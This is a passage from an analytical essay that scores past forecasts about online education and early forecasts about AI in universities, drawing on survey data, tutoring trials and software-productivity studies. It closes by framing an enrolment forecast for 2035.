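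Knowledge of universities helped some forecasters in the table. Heeger ran a university, Kelly had taught at a community college, and Kelchen studied college finances. But other people with this knowledge still expected too much. Sixteen research universities helped found U21Global, and the academic leaders who expected an online majority by 2018 were running colleges at the time. Duderstadt, who took Drucker's warning seriously, had led the University of Michigan.

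Tetlock and colleagues found a similarly mixed result. Specialists on nuclear proliferation were more accurate than other forecasters, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. Specialists on borders did about the same as the others, scoring 0.097 against 0.092. The groups were small, with only nine border specialists, so it is safest to conclude that expertise helps on some questions. For colleges, the useful expertise may be very narrow, since they came fairly close when they forecast their combined online enrolment for the coming autumn.

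### Two styles of thinking

Tetlock's earlier and much larger study lasted almost 20 years. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), about 280 participants, including economists, political scientists, journalists and intelligence analysts, made some 28,000 predictions. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives a total of more than 82,000, probably because each question had three possible answers and participants gave a probability for each.

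In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's 2005 book, Collins explains that participants divided ten points among three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Tetlock then scored their calibration and discrimination.

The average expert did slightly better than someone who gave all three outcomes the same chance, and slightly worse than a rule that extended the recent past. Events that experts called 90% likely happened about 70% of the time. A group of Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts, which undercuts the common conclusion that experts know nothing. Collins also reports Caplan's objection that Tetlock asked only hard questions with a few sensible answers, and that experts would look better if some of the options were absurd.

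Forecasters' accuracy depended on their style of thinking and little on their credentials. Tetlock called people who explained most things with one big idea hedgehogs, and those who combined many ideas and doubted all of them foxes. Foxes were better calibrated and better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. When events surprised them, foxes changed their minds by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%.

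Foxes, however, overestimated probabilities when they considered detailed scenarios. Tetlock asked some participants whether Canada would break up, then asked about many specific ways it could break up or stay together. The probabilities of these scenarios should have added up to 100%, but the foxes' added up to 209%. People who can imagine many ways for something to happen may find too many of them plausible. Forecasters who imagined online lectures emptying campuses could have made the same mistake.

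Christensen and Caplan both resemble hedgehogs, since each relied on one big theory. Christensen applied his to industry after industry and Caplan relied on signalling, but only Caplan's forecast was accurate. Heeger sounds more like a fox, though a few sentences in a newspaper are poor evidence of how he thinks.

Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* (2011) describes the economist John Cochrane's defense of hedgehogs, which is that they do best at conditional forecasts, such as how much a large stimulus would change national income. Noam's article makes forecasts of this kind, but their conditions were never met on any scale, so his best claims went untested.

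### The kind of thing predicted

The forecasts' accuracy varied most with what was being forecast. All seven forecasts about use got the direction right, though only those by Heeger and the colleges came close. Three of the four about providers greatly overestimated how well new or for-profit ones would do. The one forecast about price has not come true. Of the four about survival, the two that predicted many colleges would disappear are proving badly wrong.

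Other research also finds that accuracy depends on the subject of the forecast. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) checked 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had predicted in 1967 for the rest of the century. Fewer than half arrived in time, but about 80% of those in computers and communication did. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why.

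Forecasts of use in education were probably more accurate because use depended on fewer people. A college could put a course online and a student could sign up for it, but other colleges would close only if employers, accreditors and Congress cooperated and the other predicted steps also happened.

There are exceptions in both directions. Ambient Insight's forecast of use was wrong by a factor of nearly four. Caplan's forecast of survival was right, because he expected little to change. Caution alone does not explain accuracy, since Kelly predicted a collapse of for-profit colleges and did much better than Miller, who expected growth.

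### How much 16 forecasts can show

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for lessons in old forecasts of ten years or more but learned very little. Many were too vague to score, and others could only be checked against records that no longer existed. Hardly any came with probabilities or a simple benchmark, and few forecasters had much reason to be accurate.

College forecasts are easier to evaluate because federal records cover most of the outcomes and past enrolment provides a benchmark. But Muehlhauser's objection that forecasters weren't randomly assigned to their methods still applies in full. We can't tell whether using base rates made Kelchen cautious or whether he chose them because he was already cautious.

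New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that a follow-up to the work by Fye's group checked 1,055 forecasts and still could not produce a model that predicted which would be accurate. With only 16 forecasts and five or more explanations to try, there is a better than even chance that at least one useless explanation would seem to fit as well as financial interest did.

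The scoring is also less objective than a table makes it look. Kurzweil's admirers credited him with 86% accuracy on a list of predictions that Luu scored at 7%. Cato Institute's *What to Make of the Wave of College Closures* similarly defended the closure forecast by counting 726 closures, or about 15% of all institutions, with six years left in the forecast period, but that count includes for-profit colleges.

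Hindsight can also make scorers too harsh. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) commissioned a check of predictions from the nonfiction of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky chose them because they were famous for their stories, which avoids picking people for their lucky guesses. On predictions at least 30 years ahead, Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time and Heinlein about 35% of the time. Karnofsky thought that this was respectable for people who were mostly guessing, and that Asimov's correct predictions were far from obvious when he made them.

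Leech, one of the scorers, often smirked at a claim before realising that it had come true under another name. A reader of Karnofsky's essay objected that the scorers had marked as wrong Heinlein's 1949 prediction that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. People first reached orbit in 1961, which supports the objection. Karnofsky's figures and Luu's can't be compared directly, because they are based on different people's predictions and different marking standards. Neither set of figures shows how often a forecaster of average skill would have been right about the same things.

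The forecasts about colleges were also all tested by the same events. If Congress had allowed students to spend federal aid on unaccredited online courses in 2012, job applicants might have touted Udacity degrees, prices might have fallen much further, and many more small colleges might have closed. The forecasts by Thrun, Gates, and Christensen and Horn would then all have looked better, and Caplan might have lost his bet.

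## Scoring early forecasts about AI and universities

A fourth wave of forecasts followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Some of the forecasters had made earlier predictions about technology in education. Bill Gates had predicted in 2010 that free web lectures would be better than any single university, and Sal Khan, who founded the free lesson site Khan Academy, had promised that videos would transform schooling. Their new forecasts were mainly about schoolchildren, so they apply to universities only indirectly.

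### What the forecasters said

Gates spoke at an education conference in San Diego in April 2023, and reporters wrote that he expected chatbots to help children learn to read and improve their writing within 18 months, or by October 2024. His best-known line, that AI would be "as good a tutor as any human ever could", has no date, and GeekWire reported that he expected this to happen eventually. Other writers merged the two predictions. The education historian Diane Ravitch (2023) wrote that Gates expected AI to teach reading and writing better and more cheaply than a human within 18 months, although in the news report she quoted, he expected it only to help. NDTV's *Bill Gates Says AI Chatbots Will Teach Children To Read, Write* (2023) is dated July and places the speech "on Tuesday", so a scorer who relied on it would set the deadline three months late.

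The forecast came true if "help" means that some children got useful feedback from a chatbot, but that was almost certain to happen. By a stricter standard, children with the software must read better than similar children without it. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, ran two randomised trials of an AI reading platform in elementary schools and found that children engaged with it more when a human tutor sat with them. This falls well short of showing that a chatbot can teach reading by itself.

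Sal Khan made a larger forecast in a 2023 TED talk, saying AI was about to bring "probably the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen", according to Khan Academy's *Sal Khan’s 2023 TED Talk*. He predicted that every student on the planet would get a personal tutor and every teacher an assistant. He gave no deadline, but his phrase "at the cusp" suggests he expected this soon.

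Three years later Khan told the news site Chalkbeat that for many students his chatbot, Khanmigo, had been "a non-event", because they hardly used it (interview reprinted in the Star-Telegram as *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*). In a later note, *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, Khan objected to people who took this to mean that AI tutoring had failed. He wrote that he had been describing the first version, and that the new one prompts students to explain their reasoning instead of waiting for questions.

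A two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools supports his first comment. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) found that students assigned to use Khanmigo in remedial maths gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the same as Khan Academy's exercises achieve without AI. This was 3 to 4% of the gain Khan had hoped for, citing a 1984 study in which one-to-one tutoring raised results by two standard deviations. Nearly every student tried the chatbot, but the median student messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake.

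Early evidence has been less favourable for the other half of Khan's forecast, the AI assistant for teachers. FutureEd reported on a randomised trial in which students felt less motivated when their teachers had one. The students of weaker teachers also scored lower on final exams.

In July 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the podcaster Theo Von that his child would "probably not" go to college, and that in 18 years, by 2043, college would look like "a very, very different thing", as NDTV reported. One child's choice is almost no evidence about universities, and Altman did not say how to measure "different". It is also unclear how much the forecast is based on AI, since Fortune (2025) traced his doubts about college back to a 2013 blog post. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told the same podcaster that there would have to be "a reckoning", as Fortune reported in October 2025.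 He gave no date or measure.

Sceptics have mostly offered arguments rather than dated predictions. The essayist Freddie deBoer complained that Khan had promised a revolution for more than a decade and that it never came, and Watters (2026) made much the same point in *And I Would Have Gotten Away With It Too*. This base-rate argument has been a good one so far, but it is hard to score because it implies only a low probability of a revolution, with no date attached.

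The pessimistic view that Khan set out to rebut in 2023 is easier to test. In a transcript on Podchaser, he summarised the view that students would use ChatGPT to cheat, they would not learn, and education would be completely undermined. This is an opponent's summary, and it links predictions in the kind of chain that misled earlier forecasters.

In the table, "partly due" means that a scorer can already check some of the claims.

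| Forecast | Deadline | Status | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates, 2023: AI helps children learn to read and write | October 2024 | Due | Met if any help counts, unproven if children must read better |
| Gates, 2023: AI tutors as good as any human | None | Open | Trials give mixed results |
| Gates, 2023: far more financial failures than successes in education technology at first | "Short run" | Partly due | Needs a count of companies |
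| Khan, 2023: a tutor for every student, an assistant for every teacher | None | Open | Low use and small gains in Tennessee |
| Pessimists, 2023, as Khan described them | None | Partly due | Right about use, mixed on learning |
| Altman, 2025: college "very, very different" | 2043 | Open | Too early |
| Zuckerberg, 2025: a reckoning for college | None | Cannot be scored | |

### How many students use AI

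The clearest yearly figures come from the United Kingdom. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), written for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, reports answers collected from 1,054 full-time undergraduates in December 2025.

| UK undergraduates who | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI for any purpose | 66% | 92% | 95% |
| Used it to prepare assessed work | 53% | 89% | 94% |
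| Put AI-written text straight into assessed work | 3% | 8% | 12% |
| Said their university provides AI tools | 9% | 23% | 38% |

Any forecast that students would quickly tire of chatbots was wrong. The only sign of declining interest is that the share of students who use AI to generate text fell from 64% to 56% in the latest year. Stephenson and Armstrong suggest that students may have moved to more specialised tools.

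The top row is a generous measure, though, because it counts Google Translate and YouTube's automatic captions as well as ChatGPT. The second row is a better guide to studying. The survey's sponsor, Kortext, sells a study tool that appears among the examples. A different organisation did the polling in 2024, which weakens the comparison with that year.

Even so, AI spread far faster than online courses, which did not reach half of American students until the pandemic. The comparison favours AI, because a student can open a chatbot without anyone's permission, whereas a college had to build each online course and enrol people in it. Students also don't always use the AI tools available to them. When the University of Maryland tested its own AI study assistant, only 15% of the students in the trial used it, according to *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026).

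### What trials of AI tutors found

Students who use AI heavily may be learning more or less. Rogelberg (2026) reported a study of 26,811 Chinese school students in which those who took up AI scored 18% higher on homework and 20% lower on exams. The students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so other differences may explain part of the gap. But the study shows why a fair test has to measure what students can do without AI.

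Enthusiasts most often cite a Harvard study. Greg Kestin and colleagues gave 194 physics students one lesson from an AI tutor and one in an active-learning class, over two consecutive weeks, and compared their scores on tests afterwards. Students scored 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations higher after the AI lessons, according to The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, which is a very large effect for education. But the study covered only two weeks of one course at one of the most selective universities in the world, and it is much harder to design a whole degree well than a single lesson.

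Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found the opposite with about a thousand high school students in Turkey, who practised maths with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Students who had unrestricted help later did 17% worse on an exam without it than students who had never had it. A second version that gave guided help essentially removed the harm, according to the summary in Human-AI Coevolution, though that is not the same as a benefit.

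Limits on AI use don't always help students learn. Fischer, Rau and Rilke had 334 university students study economics in a single session, some with a GPT-4 tutor. The tutor raised test scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students who could use it throughout did better than those who had to read on their own first. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a similar gain of 0.25 standard deviations among undergraduates learning a new topic, and the gain was still there a week later.

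In autumn 2025, in one of two trials that ran for a full university term, Maryland randomly assigned 30 instructors, with 2,379 students, to teach with or without its assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew on each course's own materials. Liu, Sweet and colleagues reported in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor* that final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant in comparisons between sections of the same course, and 0.29 lower across all courses. Students with the assistant also participated much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for first-generation students as for others.

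This result is hard to square with the low use. If the assistant harmed only the 15% who used it, each of them would have lost about

0.29 / 0.15 = 1.9 standard deviations

which would take a middling student to the bottom 3% of the class. If the 15% includes the control group, perhaps 30% of those offered the tool used it, and the loss would still be about one standard deviation. Neither figure is plausible for a study aid that most people ignored. Perhaps instructors who had the assistant taught differently, or perhaps the two groups of instructors differed by chance, which can easily happen with only 30. The wider estimate also misses the usual 5% standard of statistical significance.

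By contrast, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), the newest large trial, found that AI tools raised scores on supervised, in-person exams by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations, which would move an average student to about the 60th to 63rd percentile. Engagement and satisfaction did not change measurably. The trial followed 7,200 students from spring 2025 to spring 2026. Instructors in subjects such as statistics and data analysis proposed their own AI tools, and the researchers randomly chose which classes got them immediately and which got them a term later. The tools ranged from coaches that withhold the answer to simulated clients that question a student's model, so the result does not come from a single AI model.

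| Trial | Students | AI tool | Effect, in standard deviations unless stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and colleagues | 194 at Harvard | Physics tutor in place of a class | +0.73 to +1.3 |
| Fischer and colleagues | 334 at university | GPT-4 tutor, one session | +0.23 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Undergraduates | AI access, one topic | +0.25 |
| Bastani and colleagues | About 1,000 in Turkish high schools | GPT-4, unrestricted | 17% lower exam scores |
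| Oreopoulos and Low | 18 Tennessee middle schools | Khanmigo | +0.06 to +0.08 |
| Liu and colleagues | 2,379 at Maryland | GPT-4o course assistant | −0.29 to −0.37 |
| Li and colleagues | 7,200 at 19 universities | Instructors' own designs | +0.26 to +0.32 |

Li and colleagues credit their result to instructors who knew their own students. That may be right, but Maryland's instructors also chose the materials and the tutoring mode, so the two trials differ less than their explanation suggests. The trials also differ in what they measured. One used course grades, which can include homework that students in either group did with ChatGPT, and the other used a supervised exam, which excludes such work.

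There are also reasons for caution about the positive result. The instructors volunteered, knew whether their class had the tools, and in many cases co-wrote the paper, so they could have taught or marked the classes slightly differently. The researchers dropped ten class-terms (one class in one term) from the learning analysis because students could have used AI in the exams, which was sensible but not in the original plan. The lower end of the confidence interval for the class-level estimate is only 0.02. Still, the study is the best evidence so far that AI can help in ordinary university courses. Bastani, whose earlier trial is usually cited as a warning, helped to run the study.

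GPT-4 and GPT-4o are far weaker than the models of late 2026, so the older trials may understate what an AI tutor can now do. Better models might not have changed the results in Turkey or Tennessee, though, because the students there either let the AI do the work or didn't talk to it, and a stronger model is also better at doing the homework.

Both term-long university trials added AI to courses that human instructors were still teaching. They test whether AI improves a course, so they provide very little evidence on whether it could replace one.

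### What universities have changed

Assessment has changed most. In the British survey, 65% of students agreed that their university had changed assessment a lot because of AI, up from 56% a year earlier. Some universities have gone back to conventional exams, and some now set one kind of assessment that excludes AI and another that requires it. Several students told the researchers they worried about being falsely accused of cheating, including some who said they had never used AI to write an assignment.

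Universities are less sure about AI in teaching. Equal shares of British students agreed and disagreed that their university encouraged them to use AI. In the United States, committees at MIT and Brown published reports on AI in teaching in the summer of 2026, and Maryland has held back the wider release of its AI assistant. These changes affect how universities teach and test, but the same institutions still set the courses and award the degrees.

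American students are still enrolling in college. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026) counted 18.6 million students in the spring, up 1.0% from a year earlier, and the preliminary autumn total was almost unchanged. *Americans may have soured on college* (Barshay, 2026) notes that opinion of college has changed much more than behaviour.

Students' choice of subject has changed more than total enrolment. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center found that enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at four-year colleges this autumn and by 10.4% among graduate students, while enrolment in health subjects grew by 6.2% and 2.0% respectively. Enrolment in master's degrees fell by 3.7%. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) lists uncertainty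 about AI among the causes, alongside cost and the new limits on federal loans. The loan limits began in July, just before the fall in master's students, so a scorer shouldn't attribute that fall to AI. The drop in computing is better evidence of an effect, since it also occurred among undergraduates, who aren't subject to the limits on graduate loans. But undergraduate enrolment as a whole rose by 0.6%, so those students appear to be choosing other subjects.

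### What four quiet years can show

No wave of closures has followed ChatGPT, but this is weak evidence about the next decade. Suppose someone in 2022 gave a 10% chance that AI would close a large share of colleges by 2037. Even if that were going to happen, the first four years would probably look normal, say with a chance of 80%. If it were not going to happen, they would look normal with a chance of 95%. These numbers are invented, but they show how far the forecaster should now move:

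(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.086

Her estimate should fall from 10% to about 9%. It would fall much further if she had expected the closures to begin immediately, because then four normal years would be a surprise.

Forecasts about the web were also hard to score early. Someone scoring them in 1999, four years after Noam's article, would have been right to doubt that universities were collapsing, but would have had little reason to expect how many students would one day study entirely online.

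## Deciding which lessons carry over to claims about AI

Forecasters of online education were seldom wrong about what the technology could do. Video did bring good lectures to anyone with an internet connection. Their mistakes were mostly about how students, employers and colleges would respond. Claims about AI mix the same kinds of prediction, so it helps to sort them into four levels before applying lessons from higher education.

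| Level | Example of a claim | How to check it | What the university record suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI can solve a famous problem in mathematics | Give it the problem | Nothing either way |
| Use | 18% of American working hours will involve AI by 2030 | Surveys and usage logs | Little: the direction was right, but AI has spread much faster |
| Output | AI will double the software that companies release | Finished products, exam results, costs | Expect smaller gains than early tests imply |
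| Institutional change | AI will empty universities | Enrolment, closures, laws | Expect much less change, and later |

### Capability forecasts have often been too low

It would be a mistake to extend the distrust of technologists learned from the MOOC years to their claims about what AI will soon be able to do. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviewed 38 questions from a 2022 tournament. Experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) both underestimated how well language models would score on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the superforecasters did so by more.

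*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a standing panel of 339 experts that the Forecasting Research Institute now surveys. In late 2025 the panel's median expert expected the best AI model to solve 33% of a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% just after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that 33% was five problems out of 15, so the jump was less dramatic than it sounds, but it still came five years earlier than the median expert expected.

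In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

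LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked the same panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous questions in mathematics. The panel's answer was 20% by 2030, according to Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved one of the problems, the Riemann hypothesis, with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. One such result is only weak evidence against a forecast of 20%, and these misses share a cause, the rapid progress of the same few models.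 But in every case the experts underestimated AI's progress.

AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They do less well when the answer is hard to check. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents wrote when asked to do open-ended research. Tests of this kind are the way to settle claims about capability, and the fate of virtual universities has no bearing on their results.

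Predictions about a technology's capabilities can be much more accurate than predictions about its social effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote an essay predicting what AI would look like in 2026. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) disagree with him about the future but call his technical predictions "eerily accurate". His predictions about social effects were mostly wrong, even about the direction of change, as he later conceded.

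### The case for expecting slow change again

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument that the old lessons apply to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal. They distinguish inventing a method, building products with it, and adopting those products, which requires people to learn new habits and organisations to change their structure and rules. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can proceed. They expect the large economic and social effects to take decades, even if the models keep improving quickly.

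Economic history gives them some support. An article published by the IMF (2025) cites the historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam power raised British productivity only after 1830, later and by less than people had thought. Steam-powered industries were at first a small part of the economy, and factory owners had to bring workers together under one roof. Electricity later required new production lines, and computers required new ways of running an office.

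Universities face an unusual number of such limits. A model might teach organic chemistry superbly next year, but it could not award an accredited degree. Federal student aid would not pay for a course with no human instructor, and a hospital could not hire the course's graduates as nurses until a state licensed them. Better software would not have shortened the roughly seven years Congress took to go from a small trial of fully online colleges to lifting its limit on them.

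The AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid progress, disagrees. Its article *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not the most cautious. Hospitals have been slow to buy AI systems that predict disease, but the article cites a study in which 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking their institutions. The group also expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and to become capable enough to overcome many of the barriers to adoption, for example by helping governments cut red tape.

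The point about bold users is right about the use of AI, since nearly all students took up chatbots without waiting for their universities. It is less convincing about institutions, because a student can't safely skip a degree unless employers will hire her without one. That would change if a few large employers began to hire on the results of AI-run tests and did better than their rivals.

Self-improving AI is a bigger difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor. They doubt it would remove barriers outside the technology, but they acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if such AI arrives. Their view is also hard to score as a forecast. They say the world of 2027 will look much like that of 2025, but they decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think that depends on choices people haven't made yet.

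### The case that AI is different

Recorded lectures deliver content, but people still have to answer questions, mark essays and notice when a student stops turning up, so online courses needed about as many instructors as classroom ones. AI can do much of this work. If it does the work well, a college could teach thousands of students with very few staff, and the price forecasts that failed after 2010 might come true. But teaching is only part of what colleges spend money on and what students pay for. Unlike a recorded lecture, AI can also do students' homework, so a cheap AI college would have to spend more on supervised exams.

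AI also keeps improving. Unlike a lecture recorded in 2012, a tutor built on an AI model can improve whenever the model does. Evidence from software is mixed on how much this matters in practice. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that each generation of coding tools raised programmers' activity further. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that AI users at one company gained more than colleagues who didn't use AI after a new model came out, but the estimate is imprecise because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release.

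More than a billion people use AI, so habit seems a much weaker barrier than it was for online courses. But the number of users can mislead, as it did when MOOC companies counted registrations. In a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan noted that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. A study of programmers published in *Science* found a similar gap. The Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code* reports that AI wrote 29% of new American code by early 2025, and Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that it had raised productivity by only 3.6% at the end of 2024.

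The expert panel's median forecast is that AI will assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from a baseline that Aigazine gives as 4.1%. That implies growth of about 34% a year for five years, which is fast but believable for tools that people can start using without permission. The forecast will be easy to score because it has a date, a number and a baseline. The same article reports odds of 23% on "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but that figure is less reliable. Panelists had to predict a later judgement by the panel itself, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report after readers noticed that it had misinterpreted the answers, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

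The most serious difference is that AI may change how much employers value a degree. The web changed how colleges could teach but had little effect on the jobs their graduates wanted. AI can do some of the work that companies used to give to new graduates. At 15 large technology companies, people with a year's experience or less made up 7% of new hires in late 2025, down from 15% in 2023. If a degree stops leading to a job, few people will spend four years earning the degree, even with accreditation and federal aid.

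However, some of the panel's forecasters blamed the wider economy for the fall in hiring. Fewer jobs for beginners could also increase enrolment for a while, since people often go back to college when they can't find work. And AI makes it easy to produce a polished application or work sample, so employers may rely more on credentials that required supervised exams. A degree could lose value if employers think students used AI to get through it, or gain value if it is one of the few proofs of skill left. Nobody yet has good evidence on which effect will be larger.

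A logical objection to using history at all is that a gradual start does not show that AI is like earlier technologies, because a much more radical change could also start gradually (oliviahelens, *AI is Not Normal Technology*). This is correct, but oliviahelens still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right on whether AI will have made the labour market unrecognisable by 2035, the date of the forecast below.

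### What AI had changed elsewhere by 2026

Software is the best place to look for large effects, because programmers adopted AI early and keep detailed records. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers and compared each one with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own.

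| Stage of the work | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A 180% rise in commits led to only a 30% rise in releases. In four large app stores, the number of new apps rose but people did not use new apps more. Demirer and colleagues attribute this pattern to human bottlenecks, because people have to decide what to build, check the code and launch the product, and extra code is a poor substitute for that work. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, at only 0.25.

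A simplified version of their model shows what this implies. Suppose a product needs coding, C, and human checking, H, in equal measure, and both start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

(0.5 × C⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI multiplies coding by 2.8 and checking stays the same, output rises by 24%, and even unlimited coding would raise it by only 26%. If AI speeds up checking by 2.8 times as well, output rises to 2.8 times its original level. The gain therefore depends largely on whether people keep the last stages for themselves.

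Evidence from the company that He and colleagues studied suggests that they may not. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double their output, measured in pull requests, within a year. The average rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Comparing developers with colleagues in the same months, the researchers cautiously credit AI with a 46% increase. The load on each reviewer doubled, and the company responded by automating review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that engineers later had to undo stayed flat.

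These results don't contradict those of Demirer and colleagues, who found an even larger rise in pull requests. Neither study shows that companies finished twice as many products. Because their company paid for unlimited AI use, He and colleagues regard it as close to a best case. Even there, the gain was 44% in code projects started since 2022 and only 12% in older ones, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. This suggests that old institutions may gain less from AI, though the newer projects also used more modern programming languages.

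Weather forecasting shows how quickly institutions can adopt AI when they can see that it works. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) compared forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. Google DeepMind's model predicted storm paths better than the center's official forecasts, by up to 30% five days ahead. Forecasters learn within days where a storm went, so they can compare models every season, whereas a university may wait years to learn whether a new way of teaching produced better engineers. The center also kept its role, since its human forecasters still issue the official warnings.

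AI led arXiv, the website where scientists post papers before publication, to limit submissions. The site's managers reported in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and that moderators were seeing more thin papers on narrow subjects. From 1 October they limited each submitter to two papers a month, which they called a stopgap. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). As at the software company, AI helped people produce work faster than others could check it. ArXiv limited submissions instead of automating the checking, and it acted quickly because its own staff could set the rule.

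Call centre jobs should be among the easiest for AI to replace, since chatbots can answer many routine questions. The data firm Revelio Labs (2026) reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that global call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries as chatbots spread, but the timing does not prove that AI caused it. In the Philippines, the industry's association says its companies added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). A 5% fall in almost three years is a real change, but nearly all of the jobs remain.

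In all these cases, use spread quickly and output of some kind rose. Organisations changed where one manager or one office could decide to change them. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that bottlenecks are important, but the automated code reviews suggest that some bottlenecks may last months instead of decades.

### Turning "AI will empty universities" into a forecast for 2035

The claim needs a measure first. One fair version is that American degree-granting colleges will have at least 25% fewer students in autumn 2035 than in autumn 2025, according to IPEDS. That would mean a fall from about 19 million students to a little over 14 million. "Empty" suggests a larger fall, so this reading is generous to the claim. If IPEDS has no figure for 2035, the National Student Clearinghouse's estimates would be used instead, to avoid the problem that left one of Bryan Caplan's bets unresolved.

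This version counts all students, whether they study online or in person. A forecast about campuses would need a different measure, such as the number of students who take at least one course in person. These students made up 73.5% of the total in 2024. If total enrolment stays the same and the fully online share keeps rising at its pace from 2014 to 2019, the number of campus students would fall by about 11% by 2035. At the faster pace of 2019 to 2024, it would fall by about 27%, even without any effect from AI.

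The base rate for total enrolment comes from the 44 ten-year windows in the federal counts from 1970 to 2023. Enrolment fell in only five, all starting between 2009 and 2013, and the largest fall was about 11%. The five windows overlap, so they reflect a single decline. A 25% fall would be more than twice as large as any of these. The number of 18-year-olds is starting to shrink, which makes some decline more likely than usual. A reasonable estimate of the chance of a 25% fall without AI is 3%.

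AI could raise that figure mainly by making degrees much less valuable to employers. Suppose the chance of this happening by the early 2030s is 20%. Experts have repeatedly underestimated AI's abilities and companies are already hiring fewer beginners, so the chance should not be much lower. But nine years is a short time for employers, licensing boards and parents to change their minds, so a much higher estimate would be hard to justify. The panel's median expert expects beginners' share of hiring at large technology companies to be about the same in 2040 as it is now.

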